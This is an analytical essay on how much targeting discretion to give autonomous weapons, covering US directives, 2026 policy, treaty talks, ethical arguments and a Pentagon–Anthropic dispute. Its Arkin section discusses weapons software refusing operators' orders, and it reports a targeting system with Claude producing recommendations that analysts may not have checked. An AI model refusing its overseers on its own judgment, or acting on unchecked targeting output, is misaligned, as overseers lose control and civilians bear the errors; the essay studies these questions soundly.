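Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight and the law has never required it, so on one reading the duty binds only people who have both the information and the means to stop an attack. A commander who leaves the battery unwatched then doesn't breach the duty when it fires at something a watcher would have recognised as civilian. But a person chose the shell's target shortly before it landed, whereas the battery may go on choosing targets for four hours. The commander's obligation therefore depends on what counts as "the attack", which the treaty's text doesn't settle.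 If the whole watch is one attack, the commander needs some means of following events and stopping the battery throughout. If each shot is a separate attack, there are only a few seconds in which to call it off, and perhaps only the battery's own software can act that quickly.

Under Article 36, parties to the Protocol must also review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the result depends heavily on the setting, so legal approval to use the battery in closed airspace does not cover its use beside a flying club.

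### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and the word "loop" does not appear in the directive.

That phrase is broad. It concerns what the design makes possible, and a commander can exercise judgement over the use of force by deciding where and when to switch the battery on, without seeing any particular target. The Department also does not define "appropriate". A US government paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons explained in 2018 that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon, and that it need not mean manual control. A rule requiring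 a person to approve every shot would have ruled out the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun. Under the looser rule, two commanders can both comply while one gives the battery far more discretion than the other.

The clause on time and area is more useful to a commander. It requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator when an engagement goes beyond the time or area that its commander and operator intended. If the battery follows a drone past the edge of its sector and can't get an answer because the enemy has jammed the operator's link, it must stop, since silence does not count as permission under this clause. Testing and training must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will comply.

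The directive's clause resembles the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57, but it applies when an engagement goes beyond its limits, rather than when the target turns out to be one that nobody may attack. The weapon can check those limits only if somebody has stated them. If a battery misidentifies a helicopter in the middle of its sector, with plenty of time left, the clause may not require it to break off.

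Other clauses require controls that make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take by itself, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as space, must also use weapons in ways consistent with how they were tested and approved. If engineers tested the battery only over desert, its use at a coastal airfield full of gulls is open to question, even when the commander urgently needs it there.

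### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

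The airfield battery would probably not need this review. The Department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, provided that the targets are military equipment or supplies. Fairly small changes in how the battery is used would remove the exemption.

| Intended use of the weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
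| An operator selects every drone, and the weapon has no autonomous mode | No |
| The weapon selects incoming drones near the airfield, and an operator supervises | No |
| The weapon selects incoming drones and shoots them down, and nobody supervises | Yes |
| The weapon selects people approaching the fence, and an operator supervises | Yes |
| The weapon searches for drone crews' vehicles 30 km away, and an operator supervises | Yes |
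| The weapon only jams drones, without lethal or physical force | No |

The exemption depends on effective supervision. If drills show that the operators at the airfield can't react in time to prevent unacceptable damage, the battery arguably no longer counts as operator-supervised and needs the senior review. Combatant commanders must also prevent use outside the exemptions without specific approval, so the airfield commander can't leave the battery running unsupervised without that approval.

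A weapon that does not go through senior review must still meet the rules on testing, legal review and human judgement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need.

It is unclear how often such reviews take place. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review set up in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The exemptions may partly explain the lack of known reviews, since they cover defensive guns of the kind navies have used for decades. Specialists told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision at least made the process usable. The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but it set no major new limits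 on what the Pentagon may build.

### When an engagement counts as unintended

The directive's guidelines are meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, a term the Department redefined in 2023. The 2012 directive defined an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that "human operators" did not intend to target. The current definition is a use of force "against" persons or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend to target. Both definitions include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

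The new wording also covers shots that miss. If the battery fired at a light aeroplane and missed, the old wording would not have counted an unintended engagement, because there was no damage. Adding commanders matters when the commander and the operator intend different things. Suppose the commander has excluded the corridor, and the operator deliberately lets the battery fire at an aircraft inside it. The old definition would have left the shot out because the operator intended that target. An investigator could now include it because the commander did not intend it, although the word "or" leaves room for argument.

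The Department says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not avoiding risk by never engaging. It sets no number, so the officials who approve a weapon and the commanders who use it have to decide what is acceptable. Human Rights Watch called the revised directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

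### The changes of 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the memorandum of 5 June also known as NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for the updated directive and required annual reviews after that. No updated text seems to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. President Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so part of the new policy may stay secret even if the directive is published.

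The update is supposed to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". For a weapon, respecting the chain of command could mean acting only on valid orders from the right people. The memorandum also calls for controllable AI, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having an operator who watches the battery and can halt it might well meet this requirement, so neither requirement includes a human decision before each shot.

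The concern with the chain of command may be as much about companies as machines. Under the same memorandum, agencies must ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose the battery's manufacturer has built in a lock that blocks fire into civil air corridors. The commander may value it as one more limit, but a government lawyer might ask whether it lets the company prevent the battery's use, which could depend on who can remove the lock.

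A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions about friendly fire against US troops and about whether adversaries might deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons so that host countries withdraw basing or overflight rights. An enemy could do more damage by tricking the battery at an airfield abroad into shooting down a local airliner than by attacking with any drone.

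The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April, also points towards more delegation. The official who assured Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions was describing a practice that the public text of the directive does not require.

A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September may affect a battery like the one at the airfield sooner than any of this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals before the paperwork is finished, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon.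 That last instruction is reasonable, because drones can kill people during a delay. But a commander could receive a battery before anyone has finished documenting where it works badly. The Pentagon says the memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

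A survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, gives some evidence of how closely the Pentagon's developers follow its written guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the survey in October, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff understand the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is tiny, drawn from more than 300 projects, and includes surveillance and decision aids as well as weapons. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo and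 are not binding. But the directive does require monitoring of autonomous weapons after fielding, so an autonomous weapons project has a problem if its team doesn't know who will do that monitoring.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotics is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Vincent lists deadlines for naming a commander, setting up career fields and consulting Congress, but none that concern the directive.

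### Congress

The main attraction of putting limits on autonomous weapons into the annual defence policy bill is that a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but cannot change a statute without Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, which it instructs to update the directive and take into account many of the issues in the Senate bill. Under the House approach, the department that uses the weapons would still decide what counts as appropriate human judgement.

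Neither version had become law by mid-November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes the final bill as still under negotiation, and Congress still had to pass a joint text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mostly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take control of the committees on 3 January. If Congress has not passed the bill by then, the provisions will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

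### Other positions and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target, duration, area and situations of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The airfield battery could probably operate under those rules if its order limited it to drones, a small area and a four-hour watch with an operator present. It would be less likely to comply beside the flying club, because the committee wants such weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

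Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed AI-enabled weapons without meaningful and "context-appropriate human involvement". Under this wording, as under the American phrase, the amount of involvement required depends on the circumstances, and neither government promises that a person will select each target.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them narrowly. In a paper for the Geneva talks that year, Chinese diplomats listed five features of such weapons, including the absence of human control throughout the weapon's operation and no way to stop it once it has started. A battery with a working stop button would fall outside this ban, as would nearly any other weapon an army would want to buy. Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons.

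These governments meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. Before the November 2026 review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

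The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, attributes the failure of a stronger mandate to Russian objections. Member states agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding text was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but any state that objected this time can object again in 2028.

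Supporters of a treaty do have a majority in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. By the Red Cross committee's count, 163 states backed a call for negotiations there in October. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the conference, notes that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for a separate process outside the UN framework. Governments produced the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty made without them would not bind them.

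## How much discretion to grant

A treaty is at least two years away, and the American directive does not define "appropriate" human judgement. The airfield commander therefore has to decide how much of the firing decision to hand over to the weapon, and the main reason to hand over any of it is lack of time.

### Two drones out of five

The battery detects a drone 40 seconds before it arrives. An interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach it, which leaves 30 seconds for the decision. Suppose a careful operator needs 12 seconds to look at the camera image, check the corridor, and approve or reject the shot. If five drones arrive together, the operator finishes two reviews in 24 seconds. The third would end after 36 seconds, six seconds too late, so three drones get through. Even at eight seconds a review, the operator could finish only three in time.

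The commander can gain time without delegating anything to the weapon. Three operators could share the five tracks, as long as each knew which ones the others had taken. A radar that picked out drones at 3.5 km instead of 2 km would give 70 seconds, enough for five full reviews and the interception. If neither is available, the commander must either let the weapon choose some targets or let some drones through.

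The operator could review the first two tracks, and the weapon could wait to decide on the other three until the 30-second mark, the last moment when an interceptor can still arrive in time. The weapon would then decide only on tracks that no person had time to review, after observing them for as long as possible. This requires a launcher that can engage three targets at once. If twenty drones came, the weapon would still make most of the decisions.

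### No delegation of lethal choice

Some critics would forbid even that. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that "[h]umans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes this sentence and rejects it.

One argument for the ban concerns dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that only a human being should decide to kill another, because only a human can grasp what a death means. This argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. A second argument concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when a highly autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, blaming the programmer or the commander may be unfair and blaming the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that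 it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

The usual reply to Heyns is that a gun crew shelling a map square does not consider each person in it either, and few people think this alone makes artillery wrong. Heyns's supporters can answer that a person at least chose to shell that square at that hour. The reply to Sparrow is that a commander who knowingly accepts a risk can fairly be held responsible for it. This reply is strong when the weapon fails in a way its testers had warned about, but much weaker when nobody could have predicted the failure.

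Wood's own objection is that, in practice, a rule requiring human control of each attack would outlaw the anti-missile guns and vehicle-protection systems that armed forces already use and few people object to. It might even ban a munition that scatters several warheads, if each hit counted as a separate attack.

The dignity argument doesn't apply when the airfield battery correctly identifies an attack drone, because the drone carries nobody whose dignity could be offended. Someone who opposes machines that choose to kill people could consistently let the battery choose to destroy drones.

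### Only objects, or only in defence

A middle position would therefore let machines decide to attack objects, or to fire in defence, but not to attack people. Proposals from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon's exemptions from senior review both lean towards this position. The rule is easy to state and lets navies keep their anti-missile guns. It also keeps machines from judging whether a particular person is a fighter, a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender, which they are likely to do badly.

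However, objects often have people in them. A weapon permitted to attack tanks may kill their crews, and the dignity argument doesn't explain why being inside a tank should make killing them acceptable. Supporters can answer that anyone in an enemy tank is almost certainly a combatant, but this is an argument about reliable identification, and it would also apply to some people outside vehicles.

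A weapon's defensive purpose has little to do with how often it makes mistakes. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 were defending troops. One advantage of a defensive battery is that it stays in a known place, so the commander can close the airspace around it and tell friendly pilots where not to fly. This is much harder with a weapon that searches for targets 30 km away.

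### The operational case for machines

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, goes further and argues that such weapons could reduce civilian deaths. Deptula points out that time pressure, lack of sleep, stress and hunger distort human targeting decisions but do not affect software. Uncrewed aircraft can also circle for longer than crewed ones, which leaves more time to watch a target before firing. Deptula also thinks that faster engagements shorten wars, and that a country that gave up autonomous weapons would invite attack because Russia and China are developing them.

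Deptula also draws on his time commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops had placed anti-aircraft weapons beside sites protected by the law of war, and he had crews attack the weapons with inert bombs, which destroy what they hit without exploding. He expects autonomy to bring more such precision, but in Iraq people chose the targets. A more accurate weapon does less damage to the surroundings, but if it mistakes a helicopter for a drone, it is also more likely to kill the crew.

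Deptula's legal argument is weaker. He holds that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets. But a battery that selected everything that moved would meet that definition and still be indiscriminate.

The point about fatigue is harder to dismiss, especially on a night watch when almost nothing happens. People have other weaknesses too. In a 2006 survey by US Army medical staff, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Anyone who wants a human to make every decision has to compare the machine with people who have these weaknesses.

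### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had associated it with a military code. The navy's investigators attributed much of this to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain had a little under four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, several times as long as anybody at the airfield would have.

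The case is good evidence against treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself. A software rule that blocked firing at any climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code would probably have saved the airliner. But nobody had written such a rule, and an Aegis system in fully automatic mode might have fired earlier with that track marked "hostile".

The equipment also contributed to the human error. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from changing numbers during a battle. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and correctly concluded that it was no threat. A single disaster cannot show whether people or machines are safer, because that would require comparing their mistakes on the same tracks under the same pressure.

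### Control without anyone watching

Wood defends delegating to weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, which is the kind of delegation critics like least. He thinks people can control such a weapon through the choices they make before launching it.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Whoever deploys it can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the field. Where both tanks and bulldozers are likely, they can add a camera and require every sensor to agree before the weapon fires. They can also program it never to strike anything with certain markings, and to switch itself off after an hour. Each step prevents some possible errors. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy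 loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood also argues that a person who approves each shot may have less control than one who approves none. He calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out a plan its user has thought through, and a system "will-offloading" when it recommends targets to soldiers who accept them on trust. On this account, an operator who approves five shots in half a minute because the screen labels every target "hostile" has less control than a commander who spent the afternoon setting the battery's limits and then left it to run.

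This argument is persuasive within its limits, but Wood's standard of control is low. He writes that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using that control criminally. If that is so, we can show that a commander controls the battery and still know very little about whether the commander should switch it on. Wood seems to accept this, since he says his argument is not necessarily in favour of using such weapons. He also assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after deployment.

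Autonomous weapons also differ from grenades, to which Wood compares them, in how long they operate. A grenade explodes seconds after a soldier throws it, but a battery may be on watch for four hours, and families may move into a shelter halfway through. Wood concedes that precautions must increase with the time between releasing a weapon and its hitting something. The airfield commander therefore needs to set narrower limits for a battery that nobody is monitoring than for a monitored one, or shorten its watch.

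### What should change the setting

Varying the discretion with the circumstances fits all this best, and armies already do it with the weapons control statuses hold, tight and free. The American Mind's essay would make this official doctrine for autonomous weapons. It answers the objection that commanders cannot be trusted to choose by noting that armies already trust them to set the status for human crews. That is true, but a human crew can hesitate when the status is plainly wrong for what they are seeing. A machine will apply it to every track until someone changes it, so a bad choice does more harm.

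Six circumstances matter most.

| Circumstance | Reason for more discretion | Reason for less | At the airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Attacks arrive faster than people can review them | An operator has time for a proper look | Time to review one or two drones, but not five |
| Civilians present | Closed airspace or empty sea | Houses, roads or civil flights nearby | Depends on the flying club and on where wreckage falls |
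| Target type | Uncrewed and purely military | People, or objects that civilians also use | Attack drones carry nobody |
| Identification | Several different sensors agree, and engineers have tested them in similar conditions | One sensor, or unfamiliar conditions | Speed alone cannot separate a drone from a light aeroplane |
| Communications | The link may fail and the task cannot wait | The link is dependable | A short cable to the console is hard to jam |
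| Undoing an error | The weapon can break off, or the effect wears off | A hit is final | A jammed drone may recover, but a helicopter crew will not |

Some of these circumstances can favor more discretion while others favor less, and shortage of time is the most likely to mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in a 2026 paper for Congress that speed and lost communications make autonomy attractive and also make its errors hardest to catch. When the operator has no time to decide well, the battery may not be able to either. If identification is also poor, it may be better to close the corridor, move people into shelters and accept that some drones will get through.

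Reliable target identification in one place is also weak evidence that a system will be reliable in another. Older automatic weapons, such as Patriot, follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas newer systems learn from examples and can misidentify anything unlike those examples with high confidence. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Its image recognition had been trained mostly on images from Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its developers added pictures taken there.

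A single battery may warrant different amounts of discretion for different actions, depending on whether a mistake can be reversed. If the battery can jam as well as shoot, the commander might let it jam any unknown track without human approval but set much stricter conditions for firing. Jamming a friendly drone by mistake might waste an hour's work, although interfering with a crewed aircraft's navigation would be far more serious.

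### How sure the weapon should be

Some of these considerations can go into one sum. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *F* the loss from a wrongful shot and *H* the loss from an attacker that gets through. If the battery fires, the track is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it holds fire, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. Firing has the lower expected loss when

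(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose the track could be either a drone heading for an empty hangar or a helicopter with a crew. The commander might judge a wrongful shot 50 times as bad as a miss. Then *F* = 50*H*, and the battery should fire only if *p* exceeds 50/51, or about 0.98. If the drone would instead be heading for a full barracks, the commander might put *F* at only 5*H*, and the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. If *p* were exactly 5/6, one shot in six would be wrongful.

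The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative harms that a threshold implies. If a battery arrives from the factory with its threshold set at 0.9, that setting implies that a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, whether or not anybody intended that. The commander can at least ask who chose the threshold.

*p* has to be the real probability that a track labelled "hostile" is an attack drone, which depends on what else is flying. Suppose the battery gives that label to 99 per cent of attack drones and 1 per cent of harmless tracks. If ten harmless tracks pass for every drone, the battery labels an average of 0.99 drones and 0.10 harmless tracks "hostile", so the probability is 0.99/1.09, or about 0.91. That passes the lower threshold but not the higher one. If the commander closes the corridor and only one harmless track passes for every drone, the probability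 rises to 0.99, and the same battery passes both thresholds.

Besides firing or holding, the weapon can usually wait. With 20 seconds left before the last useful launch, taking another look has almost no downside. The comparison between firing and holding applies only when waiting any longer would mean losing the shot.

Even a careful version of the sum cannot replace the legal tests. It would let a commander fire at a track that is probably civilian if *H* were large enough, but the law forbids attacks on civilians however much an attack might save. *F* combines harm to friendly crews and civilians in one figure, although different rules protect them. Proportionality must still be judged separately, and the duty to take feasible precautions can require another look even after *p* has passed the threshold. People also choose *F* and *H*, so someone who wants to fire can pick values that permit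 it. The sum is useful for deciding how cautious to be about shots that are already lawful.

### Holding fire

A commander can give a weapon different amounts of discretion to fire and to hold fire. For example, a battery might be allowed to fire only when two sensors agree, but allowed to hold fire for any reason it can detect, such as a blurred image or a track that has started to turn away.

There is a good case for this imbalance, because the operator can overrule a decision to hold fire while there is still time to launch, whereas a shot is irreversible. At the 30-second mark, however, holding fire becomes just as final. A battery with unlimited freedom to hold fire could also leave a barracks undefended, and an enemy who noticed that it never fired near the corridor would send drones along that corridor. The commander might therefore let the battery hold fire freely at first, but require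 it to alert the operator at once whenever it holds fire on a track it has labelled hostile.

### Arkin's governor and the power to refuse

A weapon that holds fire after someone has ordered it to shoot is refusing an order. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, created the best-known design for a weapon that could do this. He described it in detail in 2009 and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor is software that sits between the part of the weapon that proposes a shot and the gun itself.

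The governor checks each proposed shot against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if any applies. It then looks for an order that requires the shot, and blocks it if there is none. If the shot passes both checks, the governor estimates the damage to the surroundings and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep that damage acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.

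Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype governor in simulation. One scenario followed a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which a US drone found a large group of Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its data marked the cemetery as a protected place. The simulation showed that the logic works when the information is right. A governor at the airfield would still let the battery fire at a helicopter if the sensors had labelled it a drone and located it outside the corridor.

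Arkin hoped that autonomous weapons might eventually behave better than human soldiers, since a machine need not fire early out of fear for its own life. A governor could also stop an operator who was angry, confused or acting criminally. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but some don't dare to because they could lose their careers, a risk software doesn't face.

But whether an order is lawful often depends on facts the battery does not have, such as how many soldiers are asleep in the barracks. So it seems sensible to let a weapon refuse only on listed conditions it can check, such as a track inside the corridor or a position on a no-strike list, rather than on a general judgment of what is right. Most such refusals would apply the commander's standing limits.

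A wrongful refusal still does harm. If the governor mistakenly blocks one justified shot in 50, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one in a raid by five drones is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Using the same losses as before, the governor is worth having if it prevents at least one wrongful shot for every 50 justified shots it blocks when *F* = 50*H*, or one for every five when *F* = 5*H*.

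Letting a named person overrule the governor reduces that drawback, if the refusal comes early enough. If it comes when the track first appears, the operator has 30 seconds, enough for a 12-second review and an override. If it comes 25 seconds later, the operator has five seconds left and will probably either accept the refusal or override it without thinking. The governor should therefore check its fixed prohibitions as soon as a track appears and show the operator which one applies.

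### What forces delegate now

In current wars, militaries mostly delegate less to weapons than these arguments suggest. Ukrainian pilots fly most of their small attack drones by radio and video, and Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. On many drones, the pilot can now pick a target on the screen, and software locks on to its image and completes the attack even if the link fails.

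Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target. The pilot delegates the decision to continue the attack. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second may be out of contact for 20 seconds. If an ambulance stops beside the target in that time, nobody can call the drone off. This risk is real, but much smaller than the risk from a weapon that searches for its own targets for an hour.

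The military advantage seems large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but they explain why demand has grown. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

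Ukraine's security service went further on 1 June 2025, when it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries. It later said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes under AI control, and detonated their warheads automatically when they reached the designated targets. People had chosen those targets in advance, and parked bombers on a military airfield are about as easy to distinguish from civilian objects as any target in war.

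In February 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, still described the weapons in use in Ukraine as "partially autonomous". Developers advertise drones that can find their own targets, but there is little reliable public evidence of how often either side lets them do so.

Air defence delegates more to machines. Deptula notes that Israel's Iron Dome has a fully autonomous defensive mode, as did the naval guns that preceded it. Outside air defence, armies are handing machines the earlier stages of an engagement. ARI cites press reports that US forces in the 2026 war with Iran used Maven, with Claude built into it, to produce targets for people to approve, faster than human staff could have. ARI adds that those operations included targeting mistakes, and that it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the system's recommendations. Wood calls this kind of arrangement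 will-offloading, even though a person approves every strike.

### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to guarantee time for that check by requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The proposal would make human involvement the legal default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

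The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people can understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. As ARI reads this work, people grasp very little in under three seconds and keep gaining understanding until about seven. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, and ARI presents it as a minimum that does not guarantee good judgement. Results from drivers may not apply to an operator who has to tell a drone from a helicopter at night.

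ARI's own evidence suggests that five seconds may be too short. In one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI argues that with so little time there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual operation. In another, the army had put launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director ordered them back to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the order automatically set off an engagement. A longer pause would not have helped, because the director did not realise that the order was a decision to fire.

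At the airfield, checking five drones for five seconds each would take 25 of the 30 seconds available, but each check would be less than half as long as the operator needs. If the five windows could run at the same time, which ARI's paper leaves open, the battery would still comply with an average of one second per drone. A rule that set a minimum time for each track, with tracks reviewed one after another, would protect the operator's decision better, but it would also let more drones through in a large raid. That is presumably why ARI exempts some defensive systems. The battery might well qualify for the exemption, and then the rule would not apply where time is shortest.

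### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over who may limit what the military delegates to AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted those limits removed so it could use the models "for any lawful purpose".

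Anthropic wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. It said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making these systems more reliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted "to personally control" the US military.

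Anthropic's case was mostly about what the models can do, while Michael's complaint was mostly about who decides. Someone could agree with Anthropic that current models should not choose targets alone and still think the government, not a supplier, should make that rule. But a company can reasonably decline to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail.

The Pentagon responded in March by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation because the judge found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals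 court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different rulings largely to the wording of the laws, since the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the law in the Washington case covers "any person".

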